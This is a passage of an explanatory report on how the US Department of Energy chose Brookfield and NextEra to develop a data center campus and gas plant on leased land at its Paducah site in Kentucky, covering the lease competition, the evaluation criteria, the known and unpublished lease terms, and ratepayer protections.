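Governor Andy Beshear complained about what the companies and federal officials had told him. He acknowledged in an interview on 7 August that DOE had notified his office of a data center announcement, but said, "I was not briefed on it". He wanted to discuss with the companies the project's scope, how much power it would need, how they would supply that power, and whether they could design the project to reduce or eliminate environmental problems. He told Camacho (2026), in *‘I was not briefed’*, that he would raise these matters "with any data center project".

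DOE replied that it had notified members of Beshear's office the week before the announcement and again the week of the announcement, which it called standard practice. That is consistent with Beshear's account, because his office could have been notified without being briefed. The companies said they had contacted his office to arrange a meeting. Beshear also had a political reason to distance himself from the project, as he was considering a run for president while data centers were becoming unpopular. Still, he was asking for basic information, and the companies could have given it to him before July.

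On 6 August Beshear signed an executive order on data centers. He said that whether to welcome one would be "a very local decision" (West Kentucky Star, *Beshear issues executive order on data centers*). But at Paducah, DOE owned the land and chose the developer. The order requires developers to give the state an energy plan that shows how they will protect other electricity customers (WKYT, *‘We have to go further’*, 2026). Experts were unsure how much authority the governor had to regulate data centers without a new state law (Niemeyer, *Does Beshear’s data center executive order have ‘teeth’ without state law*, 2026).

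In June, Kentucky's Energy Planning and Inventory Commission, an independent state agency, had published advice for local officials. Its *Data Centers in Kentucky* (2026) recommends five questions, starting with whether the developer has signed an agreement to pay for the power equipment it needs. Officials who control the land or its zoning can refuse a project until they get an answer. McCracken County's officials had less leverage because they controlled neither the lease nor the choice of developer.

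George Bray, Paducah's mayor, told Niemeyer that an independent study was not "really in the cards" because of federal control, and he asked who would pay for it and who would choose the firm. "There's a train going downhill with General Matter and this data center," he said. Bray, who was then running for county judge-executive, promised to be transparent and argued that local regulation and oversight could still protect residents.

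Bray's questions about the study have workable answers. Moore had already proposed that the companies pay, and the county and DOE could choose the firm jointly. Federal control prevents the county from ordering DOE to do a study, but not from asking for one or commissioning its own. Bray's confidence in local regulation is harder to justify because the county has no numerical noise limit and its zoning has limited force on federal land.

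The Paducah Citizens Advisory Board recommended data centers at the site in 2025, so DOE can fairly say that it heard from the community early. However, the board made its recommendation before there was a specific plan to review, and none of its three requests concerned an environmental study. The recommendation is good evidence that local institutions wanted a data center, but it only weakly suggests that residents accept this one without further review.

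Many people in the region probably do want the project. *Western Kentucky welcomes data centers* (Tate, 2026) reported in November that people in the former coal country hoped the industry would bring in money. Protect McCracken County does not represent everyone in the county, and there is no known poll of residents about the Paducah campus. But people can support a data center and still want to know what it would do to their water and how loud it would be.

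The companies have promised public meetings and say community engagement will help determine where the gas plant and batteries go. Residents may also get a formal hearing on the gas plant. Kentucky generally requires private power plants that sell electricity at unregulated wholesale rates to get a certificate from a state siting board. The board examines noise, can hold a local hearing and includes two temporary members from the area. Whether NextEra's plant needs a certificate will depend on how it sells its power.

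## How the department chose Brookfield and NextEra

DOE chose the Paducah developers through a competition. It has published the schedule, criteria and eligibility rules, but it has not disclosed how many offers it received, how it scored them or why it preferred the winning one.

### From the request to the selection

The RFO is dated 31 October 2025, and DOE announced it on 4 November. It offered long-term leases on all or part of the 785-acre parcel. DOE said in the announcement that it might grant "one or more" leases, so it could have divided the land among several developers, but it chose one for the campus.

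DOE attached the RFO to a notice on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, along with slides and written answers to bidders' questions. A contract-listing site has published a machine-written summary of these documents, and its dates match those from DOE and the law firm Perkins Coie. Such summaries can omit qualifications, so this one is a good guide to the rules but not to their exact wording.

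Bidders had until 14 November to send questions. DOE held its industry day, an information session and site tour for possible bidders, on 18 December. This was awkward because companies had to ask their questions almost five weeks before the tour. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists the dates for a similar competition at Idaho National Laboratory, where the gap was only a week.

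Offers were due at 4 p.m. on 30 January 2026, six weeks after the industry day, with Christmas in between. DOE limited the technical part of each offer to 50 pages. That is short for a project this large, but DOE did not need every detail yet because the winner would still have to negotiate a lease.

People could attend the industry day online or in person, though only US citizens could join the tour. April Ladd, DOE's site lead at Paducah, described the roads, river access and power lines, and local leaders talked about economic development and power supply. More than 100 companies and individuals took part. Barber (2026), in *Paducah data center presentation draws big crowd*, names 16 of the organizations, including NextEra, Big Rivers and Paducah Power System, three of the five eventual partners. BWXT and Kairos Power, which work on nuclear reactors, also attended. Brookfield is not among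 the 16, but DOE's full list was longer, and nothing suggests bidders had to attend.

Barber does not name any of the big computing companies either. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle all took part in the industry day for the Savannah River Site nine days earlier, according to a similar summary of the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Request for Proposals*. Paducah may have attracted mainly utilities, engineering firms and nuclear companies, which would fit with a winner that builds data centers for others to use.

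The partners say in their FAQ, published as Paducah American Energy Hub, that NextEra, the local utilities and Brookfield teamed up to pursue the RFO, which suggests a joint offer. DOE's announcement describes the selection of Brookfield for the campus and NextEra for the power equipment separately, which could give the impression that DOE paired two winners. Nobody has published the offer or said who signed it.

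The head of Jackson Purchase, one of the local partners, had supported a data center at the site from early on. Greg Grissom wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright in May 2025 as board chair of Greater Paducah Economic Development. He is also president and chief executive of Jackson Purchase, according to the joint release from Brookfield and its partners, and Jackson Purchase would sell the campus its power. Utility executives often sit on development boards because new industry brings new customers, and Grissom wrote the letter months before the RFO, but he is one of the project's main local supporters and also has a business interest in it.

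DOE announced its choice on 29 July, 180 days after the deadline. It had been preparing to lease the land since at least May, when it approved the environmental exclusion, but the companies say they were selected in July.

### A lease competition, not a purchase

Federal agencies usually buy things under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for purchases. At Paducah, DOE was offering land rather than buying anything, and the winner would pay for the project. DOE told bidders that the RFO did not fall under the FAR and listed it as a "special notice" with an industry code for real estate.

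The difference matters most to the companies that lost. After a large FAR competition, the agency has to tell each losing bidder how many proposals it received, who won and, in general terms, why that bidder lost. A losing bidder can ask for a debriefing, in which the agency explains the proposal's main weaknesses and why it chose the winner. The bidder can also protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress that reviews disputes over federal purchases. A prompt protest usually stops work on the contract until GAO rules, which it must do within 100 days.

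The Government Accountability Office (GAO) generally hears protests about government purchases, not leases of government property. It makes some exceptions when a lease also brings the agency goods or services, but Perkins Coie found that DOE was buying neither through any of its four solicitations. A company that lost at Paducah would probably have to go to court and argue that DOE had acted arbitrarily or ignored its own rules. A lawsuit is slower and more expensive than a protest, and it would not automatically stop DOE from signing the lease.

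DOE also has more freedom to change the deal. If an agency awards a FAR contract and then changes it so much that it becomes a different purchase, other companies can object that they never had a chance to compete for it. DOE and Brookfield can rework the Paducah project during negotiations with less risk of such a challenge. This flexibility is useful because nobody could have settled the details of a 1.8 GW campus in 50 pages. But it also means the final project could differ a lot from the one DOE judged best, and rivals might have little recourse.

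The public also loses the information in GAO's published protest decisions, which often reveal how many companies bid, how the agency rated them and where the winner was weak. Without these decisions, outsiders depend on what DOE chooses to release or must release under the Freedom of Information Act. Under that law, DOE could withhold the bidders' confidential business information and much of its own internal discussion.

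DOE has a decent argument for keeping the results private while it is still negotiating. If Brookfield learned that it had made the only serious offer, it could push for better terms. DOE might also need to turn to another bidder if the talks failed, and that bidder would not want its plans made public. Most of this argument no longer applies once DOE signs a lease. Even now, the number of offers is hardly a trade secret, although publishing a very low number would weaken DOE's position.

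In slides from December 2025, Akers, an environmental specialist at DOE, wrote that the department was "committed to a competitive process for all sites". The RFO was public and had a deadline, and more than 100 companies and individuals attended its industry day. But attendance is weak evidence of how many made offers, because many of the organizations there were engineering firms that would more likely work for a developer than lead a project. Brookfield's selection is good evidence that its plan was better than the alternatives if DOE received ten strong offers, but if it received one, the selection shows only that DOE found the plan acceptable.

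### How DOE was supposed to judge the offers

DOE told bidders that it would weigh four criteria equally:

- project success
- experience and capabilities
- budget and financing
- regulatory compliance and siting

The names come from the machine-written summary, but they fit DOE's announcement of the RFO, in which it said it would judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability and detailed plans for getting permits. DOE also asked for "an aggressive, yet achievable, timeline", according to Perkins Coie.

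Brookfield and NextEra would have been hard to beat on experience and financing, given their size and the data centers and power plants they already own. Because the department weighted the criteria equally, those two made up half of the evaluation. A small company with a cleverer design would have had to do much better on the other criteria to win.

Their advantage on regulatory compliance and siting is less obvious. In July, almost six months after offers were due, the partners had still not decided where to put the gas plant and batteries. That is common at an early stage, and they may have offered DOE several possible locations. But the location affects permits, noise and water supply, so unless the offer was more specific than the public plan, DOE must have judged the siting plan without some important facts.

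The team also had the support of the local utilities. Bidders had to secure their own connection to the grid. They could look for a supplier elsewhere, but Big Rivers was an obvious partner because it already serves the surrounding area. It is unclear whether Big Rivers would have worked with any bidder or had committed exclusively to this team, which would have made it harder for others to compete.

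None of the four criterion names mentions rent or the project's effect on its neighbors. Either could have counted under a broader heading, and another part of the summary lists "positive community impact" among DOE's priorities. The RFO's exact text would matter to a bidder because community impact could have been worth a quarter of the evaluation, a few points within one criterion, or nothing.

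DOE has not released its scores or said who made the final decision. It also has not said whether the scores were numbers or only ratings such as "good" and "acceptable".

### Why DOE chose gas when it favored nuclear power

The RFO required new power generation, either as part of the project or through a partnership with a power company, according to Perkins Coie. That generation evidently did not have to be nuclear, but DOE offered favorable consideration to projects that combined new AI infrastructure with new nuclear generation. It also encouraged geothermal power and new kinds of energy storage.

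DOE's wording allowed for gas. Barber quoted solicitation material that opened the parcel to nuclear projects "as well as other energy generation technologies". DOE took the same approach in Idaho, where McDonald and colleagues noted that nuclear power was "not explicitly required" but would receive favorable consideration. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* describes how officials at the Idaho industry day expressed strong interest in nuclear and geothermal power but remained open to other technologies.

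DOE therefore does not seem to have broken its rules by choosing gas, but it ended up with a different project from the one it had been describing. Akers's slides still included nuclear power at Paducah a month after DOE announced the RFO. By July, the announced plan no longer included nuclear power.

DOE has not publicly explained the change. Its July announcement describes the gas plant and batteries without mentioning the earlier preference. The partners also give no reason for choosing gas. They mention only "the potential for additional advanced energy technologies in the future", which could mean reactors but does not commit anyone to building them.

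Speed is the most likely reason. Perkins Coie warned that new nuclear plants take much longer to build than the data centers that need them. In February, Barber reported that executives at Fluor, a large engineering company that attended the Paducah industry day, expected gas to power the first wave of data centers across the country. Under DOE's criteria, a reactor would have earned favorable consideration, but a bidder proposing one would have had more trouble showing that its technology was ready, that it could get permits and that its timeline was achievable.

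Gas does not look especially fast at Paducah, however. The gas plant there is due to start running in 2032 at the earliest, and some companies hope to have small reactors working by then. The better argument for gas is scale, because nobody could have been confident in January 2026 of having 2 GW of new nuclear power running at Paducah by 2032. The last two large reactors finished in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, together produce a little over 2 GW, but each took more than ten years to build and the pair cost more than $30 billion.

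This does not explain why the plan leaves out nuclear power. DOE allowed phased projects, so a developer could have started with gas and added reactors later. NNSA chose this approach at Savannah River in the same month. According to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, the data center there would begin with gas as a bridge to advanced nuclear energy. Brookfield is also familiar with nuclear technology, since it and the uranium company Cameco bought the reactor maker Westinghouse in 2023.

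DOE may not have received a credible nuclear proposal for Paducah. BWXT and Kairos Power attended the industry day, but neither has been publicly identified as a bidder. If DOE received none, it could say so without revealing anything sensitive. If it rejected one, it owes the losing company and the communities that had heard about reactors an explanation of how much weight it gave its preference for nuclear power.

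### Which Brookfield made the offer

Bidders had to be organized in the United States, have majority domestic ownership and have a physical place of business in the country. DOE also required a national security check of each bidder's foreign connections, separate from the technical evaluation, so a company with the best plan could still fail. NNSA set similar rules on organization, ownership and foreign influence at Savannah River.

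The rules allowed some foreign investment. DOE told bidders that its Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security would review any lease involving foreign ownership. A tenant would also need DOE's written consent before transferring its rights to a company under foreign influence. The consent requirement could matter later if Brookfield wants to bring other investors into the project.

NextEra, a publicly traded company based in Florida, raises no obvious question under these rules, but Brookfield does because its name covers a group of related companies with Canadian roots. The partners' fact sheet, also published as Paducah American Energy Hub, and the Associated Press story carried by ABC News both identify the developer as Brookfield Asset Management. But Spiess's *Brookfield, Partner Coalition Plan $100B Data Center Campus in Western Kentucky* gives the stock symbol of the parent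 company, Brookfield Corporation (BN). The joint release names the developer only as "Brookfield".

Brookfield Corporation is based in Toronto. Brookfield Asset Management was incorporated in British Columbia in 2022 and later moved its head office to New York, and Brookfield Corporation, its parent, has kept a large majority of its shares. A New York headquarters easily satisfies the requirement for a physical place of business. But whether a company is US-organized depends on where it is legally formed, and the location of its headquarters does not determine who owns it.

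Large investors usually set up a new company for each project, often in Delaware, rather than sign a lease in the parent company's name. That would meet the requirement to be US-organized. The requirement for majority domestic ownership is harder to meet. DOE might find a Canadian parent if it looked at who controls the new company, but an American majority if it looked at the parent's shareholders or the investors in the fund that pays for the campus. An American partner could also own more than half of the project company.

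None of these possible explanations has been confirmed. The summary of the RFO does not define domestic ownership. DOE and Brookfield have not publicly named the legal entity that made the offer or explained how it qualified. The result of the national security check is not public either.

This does not show that Brookfield was ineligible. DOE had months to examine the offer and is unlikely to have overlooked the nationality of such a well-known company. Canada is a close ally, and the US government allowed Brookfield to buy Westinghouse, whose reactors and fuel are far more sensitive than a data center. But it is unclear whether DOE applied its ownership rule as bidders would have understood it. Another company with a foreign parent might have read the same rule and decided not to bid. DOE could settle this by naming the entity, which it will have to do in the lease, and stating how it measured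 ownership.

### Andy Barr's advocacy

Representative Andy Barr said in the U.S. Department of Energy's announcement that he had "personally advocated with the Secretary to help make the project happen". He also thanked Wright for "securing a long-term commitment from the federal government to back this project".

Barr's statement shows that he lobbied Wright in favor of the project. He did not say when they spoke, or whether he had asked Wright to choose Brookfield and NextEra or only to put a data center at Paducah. He also did not claim to have changed the outcome. What they discussed would matter much more if they spoke while DOE was evaluating the offers, since Barr could hardly have been comparing bidders before the offers came in.

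Members of Congress often lobby for projects in their states, and doing so is normally legal. Barr also had a reason to emphasize his role. His House district is centered on Lexington, far from Paducah, but he had entered the 2026 race for one of Kentucky's US Senate seats, which would be decided by voters across the state. Nothing in his statement shows that politics decided the competition, but DOE has not published the scores that would help to rule that out. It would also be useful to know when the conversation took place.

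Barr's phrase "long-term commitment" is also unclear. He may have meant the planned lease, though DOE had not announced that it was signed. DOE described the project as privately funded and announced no other federal commitment that fits the phrase.

### The choices at other DOE sites

DOE issued solicitations in autumn 2025 for all four of the sites it had picked that July. Portsmouth, Ohio, was outside that group.

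| Site | How DOE sought a developer | Announced developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | Request for Offer, October 2025 | Brookfield, with NextEra for power, July 2026 | Selected; final contracts still to be negotiated in July |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Request for proposals, September 2025 | Amentum, July 2026 | Selected to negotiate a phased lease |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Not among the four 2025 solicitations | SB Energy, March 2026 | Partnership announced |
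| Idaho National Laboratory | Request for applications, September 2025 | Unclear | DOE had planned to choose by 19 December 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Request for proposals, September 2025 | Unclear | DOE had planned to choose in early or mid-2026 |

Savannah River is the closest comparison. NNSA (2026) announced on 20 July that it had selected Amentum after a competitive request for proposals. The plan is for a 1 GW data center with 2 GW of dedicated on-site generation. Amentum had also sent people to the Paducah industry day, though it is not known to have made an offer there.

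NNSA was clearer about what the selection meant than DOE was at Paducah, saying in the first sentence of its announcement that Amentum would "enter negotiations" for a lease. But it was no more open than DOE while the competition was under way. When Salem asked for a timeline in January, NNSA replied that it does not share timelines for contract awards (Salem, 2026, *RFP for Savannah River data centers closed, proposals being assessed*).

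Sources disagree on the deadline at Savannah River. Salem reported that the competition had closed on 5 December, but NNSA held its industry day on 9 December, and a listing of the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) gives a deadline of 9 January 2026. NNSA probably extended the deadline. Counting from the January date, NNSA took a little over six months to choose Amentum, about as long as DOE took at Paducah. This suggests that six months was normal for the program and not a sign of trouble with the Paducah offers.

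The Department of Energy included Portsmouth among the 16 possible sites in April 2025 but left it off the list of four in July. Eight months later, DOE announced a project there anyway, with SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. The four solicitations that Perkins Coie analyzed did not cover Portsmouth, so we cannot use the Paducah rules on domestic ownership and equal weighting to explain how DOE made that choice.

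In its July announcement, DOE described Paducah as "building on the partnership model announced at the Portsmouth Site" in Ohio. The phrase could refer to how the two projects are organized, with private companies supplying both the computing and the power. Offers for Paducah were due before DOE announced the Ohio project, so the phrase cannot refer to how the Paducah competition began. DOE may have applied lessons from Portsmouth while evaluating the Paducah offers, but it has not said which lessons.

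Idaho shows how optimistic the original schedule was. DOE gave itself six weeks, from 7 November to 19 December 2025, to review the first applications and announce a choice. According to DOE's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, it also planned to accept later applications on a rolling basis, so Idaho could end up with several developers arriving at different times.

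At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy (DOE) offered land at two sites, one beside the national laboratory, and asked for proposals by 1 December 2025. According to Akers's slides, DOE planned to make its selection in the first or second quarter of 2026. In its July and August statements on Paducah, DOE cited Portsmouth as progress but named no winner at Idaho or Oak Ridge. This suggests both competitions were running late, though DOE had no particular need to mention them in an announcement about Kentucky.

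## What the lease is known to contain and what is unpublished

DOE intends to keep ownership of the Paducah land and lease it to Brookfield. In July Brookfield and its partners said the project was "subject to negotiation and execution of definitive documentation". As of early December 2026, neither DOE nor the companies had announced a signed lease.

An unannounced signing is possible but unlikely. The U.S. Department of Energy publicized the signing of General Matter's 100-acre lease in August 2025, and it would have even more reason to publicize a lease for a $100 billion campus.

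In April 2026, DOE wrote in *CX-271063* (2026) that it "has executed a lease agreement" with General Matter. Two weeks later, it wrote in *CX-270971* (2026) that it "plans to lease" the data center parcel. In August, it said less clearly that the campus would sit on "approximately 785 acres of leased land", which could easily mislead readers into thinking that Brookfield already had a lease.

The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025), which offered land at five bases, calls a company in Brookfield's position a "potential lessee" that "may not actually become a Lessee if lease negotiations are not successful".

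### What DOE told bidders to expect

Most of the known terms are those DOE offered bidders in its 2025 RFO. DOE and Brookfield could still change them.

Perkins Coie quotes the purpose of the lease, which DOE worded the same way in all four of its 2025 solicitations. The tenant may design, finance, build, own, operate and decommission a data center, along with power plants, batteries and transmission equipment. Under that wording, the whole project could be on leased land.

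DOE does not intend to fund the project, according to the contract-listing site's summary of the department's RFO. Brookfield, its investors and its lenders would bear the loss if construction costs rise or AI companies rent less computing than Brookfield expects. A federal loan could shift some of that risk to taxpayers. McDonald and colleagues noted that in the Idaho competition, DOE encouraged applicants to explore financing from its Loan Programs Office but kept any loan separate from the lease. No such loan is known for Paducah.

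DOE would provide services at the site only if the tenant reimbursed it. These could include water and sewage treatment, since the site has plants for both. Because the equipment is old, the services could break down or cost Brookfield more than it expects. DOE could also charge too little, at the public's expense. If it billed only for daily running costs, the cleanup budget could pay for repairs that mainly benefit the campus.

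The land comes "as is, where is", which means the tenant accepts it in its present condition, without a promise that it suits the tenant's plans. If Brookfield found soft ground or buried debris, it would normally have to pay to deal with it.

This matters at Paducah because the Army made TNT on the site, at the Kentucky Ordnance Works, from December 1942 to August 1945. DOE's *Transmittal of the Leasing Data Package for Leasing Parcel A* (2025) places the factory's process areas west of the uranium plant, and the data center parcel is also on the western side. According to the RFO summary, DOE described the data center plan as a way to reindustrialize the old ordnance works. At least part of the campus may therefore stand where the Army made explosives.

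The tenant would also have to decommission the project by taking it down and restoring the land. That protects taxpayers only if the tenant can still pay for the work. A company created only to sign this lease might own little besides the campus, and if it went bankrupt, DOE could be left with hundreds of acres of empty buildings. Landlords usually deal with this risk by asking for a bond, a dedicated fund or a guarantee from the parent company. Neither DOE nor Brookfield has said whether the lease would require any of these.

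### Which land the lease would cover

Brookfield would use about 600 of the 785 acres for the data center. A company spokesperson gave that figure in WKMS's *$100B data center, gas-fired power plant to be developed* (2026), and it matches the partners' fact sheet. The remaining 185 acres are too few for either the 200-acre gas plant or the 300 acres of batteries.

The fit is slightly better than those numbers suggest. Paducah American Energy Hub describes its acreages as total site areas, of which the equipment would occupy "only a portion". NextEra might fit the gas plant or some of the batteries on the leased parcel. At Savannah River, DOE expected to lease only 250 to 450 acres, and the plan it chose there combines a 1 GW data center with 2 GW of on-site generation.

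The Department of Energy could also offer Parcel C, another 188 acres it plans to lease at Paducah. It is not known to have named a tenant for that parcel. But the two parcels together come to 973 acres, 127 short of the partners' total.

Brookfield will most likely lease the whole parcel, and NextEra will find up to 500 acres elsewhere. The U.S. Department of Energy said the power equipment would be "at or near" the campus, and the partners said "nearby". They also described only Brookfield as selected "to lease land". If NextEra built on the department's land, it would need its own lease or a sublease from Brookfield. The spare 185 acres might serve as a buffer or as room for expansion. WKMS reported that Bruce Flatt, Brookfield's chief executive, called the project "the first phase" of what the firm intends to do in the region.

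A lease can restrict the use of groundwater or require the tenant to restore the land, but those conditions would not automatically apply to a gas plant on private property. County zoning would have more force there, and DOE might have no environmental review to do. NextEra would also have to buy or lease land from private owners, so the project would lose part of the advantage of having a single landowner.

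Putting the power plant outside the fence would also affect DOE's leverage. If Brookfield broke the lease and DOE ended it, DOE would recover the data center land but would have no claim on the plant.

### Rent and the law

The Department of Energy does not have to charge market rent at Paducah. The Atomic Energy Act gives the department a general power to lease and sell property. In its May decision on the data center parcel, the department relied on the Hall Amendment, a narrower law for surplus land at closing sites, and on Part 770, its own rules for transferring land at defense nuclear sites for economic development.

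The Hall Amendment allows DOE to accept less than the fair market rent and to take payment in cash or in kind. A tenant could pay entirely by protecting and maintaining the property. Under the stricter Part 770, DOE is generally supposed to seek fair market value, but it may accept less if the land needs considerable infrastructure or if a discount would support the policy of finding new uses for old nuclear sites. Paducah could qualify on both grounds.

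The Air Force cannot give that discount because the law it used for its data center offer requires payment worth at least the lease's fair market value. It asked for that payment in money. It also wanted the right of first refusal on power from any plant a developer built on a base, which would let it take the electricity before anyone else could.

If several companies made serious offers for the Paducah parcel, DOE should have been able to get a good price. It can be reasonable to treat DOE land differently, because a parcel beside a Superfund cleanup normally attracts few tenants and a low rent may be the only way to get it back into use. However, the crowded industry day at Paducah suggests that demand for this parcel was not that weak.

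A fair rent depends on what kind of land DOE thinks it is leasing. At $10,000 an acre, a generous price for Kentucky farmland, the whole parcel would be worth about $8 million. Developers have paid more than $2 million an acre in northern Virginia, the country's largest data center market. At $2 million an acre, the Paducah parcel would be worth almost $1.6 billion. Its value is surely much closer to the lower figure, because it is far from the big data center clusters and most of its power supply has not been built yet. But an appraiser who valued the parcel as woodland would leave out much of what attracts Brookfield.

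The Hall Amendment lets DOE keep rent to run the lease, maintain the property or clean up the same site, but only to the extent that Congress has approved this in advance in a spending law. Otherwise the money goes to the Treasury. By contrast, the Air Force's leasing law reserves at least half of the cash rent for the base it came from. Even rent of $10 million a year until 2065 would cover only about 2% of Paducah's estimated $17 billion cleanup cost.

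The Hall Amendment also limits the lease to ten years, although DOE may include an option to renew for longer if it finds that this would promote national security or serve the public interest. A ten-year lease signed in early 2027 would end in early 2037, about five years after the gas plant's earliest start date, which would be too soon to satisfy lenders. The renewal option is therefore likely to be one of the most important parts of the contract, and DOE could also use its national security argument for the campus to justify the required finding.

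### General Matter's lease as a comparison

General Matter's lease is the closest available model for Brookfield's because it covers land at the same site under the same law. The U.S. Department of Energy described the main conditions of General Matter's lease to the EPA and Kentucky's regulators in June 2025, six weeks before it announced the signing, but Brookfield's lease need not contain any of them.

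The first condition limits the land to industrial use, as McCracken County's zoning code defined it on the day of the lease, so a later change in the code would not alter the condition. The definition covers industries that send pollution, glare, odor, noise or vibration beyond their premises. It would exclude homes and schools, but hardly anything a data center developer might want to build.

The groundwater rules are much tighter. General Matter may not use groundwater for any purpose or install supply wells. It may pump water out of shallow excavations during construction, but it must not materially change groundwater flow beyond what its planned facility requires. It must also report to DOE every year on whether it is complying. A similar clause would partly address the concern that building the campus could pull contaminated groundwater toward it, if DOE decided in advance how much pumping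 to allow.

DOE remains responsible for the old contamination under its cleanup agreement with the EPA and Kentucky, and it can enter the leased land to do the cleanup. But it must coordinate with General Matter and avoid materially disrupting its operations. This could be harder at a data center, which runs around the clock. If DOE needed to dig through a power cable to reach polluted soil, the contract would have to specify whether the cleanup or the data center's operations took priority, and who paid for the interruption.

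A tenant could also be sued over pollution that was there before it arrived. DOE's rules allow it to indemnify a tenant, or cover such claims, when DOE's own work released the hazardous substances. A developer must say in its proposal whether it wants that protection. Brookfield would have good reason to ask for it, but neither Brookfield nor DOE has said whether it did. Indemnification could leave taxpayers with a cost even though the project is privately funded.

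In such a dispute, General Matter would start with DOE's own study of the parcel. The study found low levels of PCBs in three of 28 samples of deeper soil, for example, so the company could show that it did not bring them. DOE's *CX-270817* (2025) describes a further step under the lease, in which General Matter carries out a Phase I environmental site assessment, a standard search of records and inspection of the land for signs of contamination.

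When its lease ends, General Matter must remove its buildings and restore the soil and ground cover to their condition at signing, unless DOE approves another use. DOE also wants a seed mix that gives pollinators nectar throughout the blooming season. Meeting the same requirement on the data center parcel would be much harder, because much of it is woodland and a forest takes decades to grow back.

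Two of General Matter's duties depend on its nuclear license. Its lease requires the company to do the environmental studies that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needs before construction, and the commission's rules require an enrichment company to show that it can pay for decommissioning. A data center has no such regulator, so DOE would have to write both protections into Brookfield's lease. DOE could meet the residents' main request simply by making an environmental study a condition of starting construction.

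DOE sent the regulators a redacted copy of the General Matter lease and revised some pages after the EPA commented. Regulators can therefore influence a lease before DOE signs it. The public has less opportunity to do so because DOE marked the documents sent with its letter to the regulators as containing controlled procurement information. DOE did clear the study of the land for release.

The cleanup agreement also requires DOE to give the EPA and Kentucky at least 90 days' notice before transferring any of the site. DOE gave notice of General Matter's lease at a meeting on 20 March 2025 and announced the signing four and a half months later. If DOE gave notice of Brookfield's lease the same way, outsiders might not have heard about it.

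### The terms nobody has published

DOE and Brookfield have not published the main commercial terms, and some may still be under negotiation. The right-hand column of this table shows how other federal leases and solicitations have handled those terms.

| Term | Data center lease at Paducah | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | Unpublished | Idaho: mainly cash, with payment in kind possible. Air Force: at least fair market value |
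| Length | "Long-term" in the RFO | Idaho: ten or more years of operation, after the development and construction periods |
| Renewal | Unpublished | Idaho: DOE considers it after a formal review |
| Old contamination | Unpublished | General Matter: DOE keeps its cleanup duties |
| Milestones | Unpublished | Idaho: six to 18 months for development, then one to two years for construction |
| Termination | Unpublished; the tenant decommissions | General Matter: the tenant removes buildings and restores the land |
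| Government computing | None known | Idaho: applicants could propose it. Air Force: may buy services but need not |

The length of General Matter's lease is uncertain. Bruce Wilcox, of Greater Paducah Economic Development, told county officials in August 2025 that it would last several decades, according to Citizen Portal's *Economic-development leaders say Paducah DOE site could host uranium enrichment* (2025). That article is weak evidence because it is a machine-written summary of a meeting. Still, a lease of several decades would be normal for an expensive plant and would fit a ten-year term with a long renewal.

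Without milestones, Brookfield could sign a lease and then wait to see whether demand for AI computing held up, while nobody else could use the land. DOE could prevent this by setting dates for financing, the start of construction and the first working computers, and by taking back any unused land. Brookfield would reasonably want extra time for delays it could not control, such as a late decision by the PSC on the power service agreement.

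DOE can divide a lease into stages, as it did in the Idaho solicitation. The tenant first gets time to obtain permits and financing, then time to build, then a long operating period. After the lease ends, it has a negotiated period to dismantle the project. According to Perkins Coie, DOE expected the same timetable for data centers at all four sites, including Oak Ridge, where it offered about 245 acres in two areas. DOE allowed power plants to follow the normal schedule for their technology. Brookfield's lease at Paducah could therefore set firm deadlines for the data center but leave the schedule largely open for the gas plant, which could start four years after the first computers.

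A share of the computing would be the most direct way for the government to benefit from a campus it justifies on national security grounds. At Idaho, applicants could offer computing or power as part of a wider agreement with DOE. DOE has not announced any similar offer from Brookfield at Paducah. Some computing for the national laboratories could be worth far more to DOE than the rent on 785 acres of woodland. It would also be harder to value, so DOE would need to publish the quantity and price for anyone to judge the deal.

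## Whether the power plan protects other electricity customers

The companies promise that the Paducah campus will not raise anyone else's electricity bill. John Ketchum, NextEra's chief executive, said in the joint release from Brookfield and its partners that the project would mean "not a dollar of added cost on an existing customer's electric bill". The partners also answer "No" when asked whether the project will affect local rates in the FAQ they publish as Paducah American Energy Hub. They argue that the data center will cover the cost of serving it, and that the gas plant will produce more power than the campus needs, which should lower prices over time.

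The promise in another passage of the release covers only "current residential and small-business electricity ratepayers." That leaves out factories, some of which also buy power through Big Rivers and its member cooperatives. Ketchum's version covers every existing customer, so it is the better standard for holding the companies accountable.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The partners base their promise on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which President Donald Trump announced with seven technology companies on 4 March 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

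Trump set out the terms in a proclamation, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The companies will "build, bring, or buy" the power they need and pay for all new power lines and equipment that serve their data centers. They will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. This last commitment is especially valuable because a data center that closes early can leave other customers paying for equipment a utility built for it.

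The American Public Power Association quotes a further condition that the power must come from "new or otherwise additive" sources. Without this condition, a company could keep its pledge by buying the output of an existing plant, whose previous customers would then have to find power elsewhere.

The Pledge has no legal force of its own. Trump declared it national policy, but the proclamation contains no penalty and assigns no agency to enforce it. The companies promise only to "voluntarily negotiate" their rates. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, describes the Pledge as "industry self-commitment rather than new statutory mandates".

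Neither Brookfield nor NextEra was among the Pledge's seven original signers. Big Rivers has signed, according to WKMS's *With more data centers on the horizon, communities worry*, but a utility's signature cannot oblige a data center to pay. Brookfield's future tenants might include some of the original signers, whose own promises would then apply to the campus. Otherwise, the Pledge will protect people in western Kentucky only if its terms are written into a contract that the PSC can enforce.

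### How much power the plan adds

Only 2 GW of the advertised 4.6 GW is new generation. The other 2.6 GW is batteries. The Energy Mag's *NextEra, Brookfield Plan $100B AI Data Center at Former Kentucky Nuclear Site* notes that these would have to charge from the gas plant or the grid. The new generation would exceed the campus's full load by 0.2 GW.

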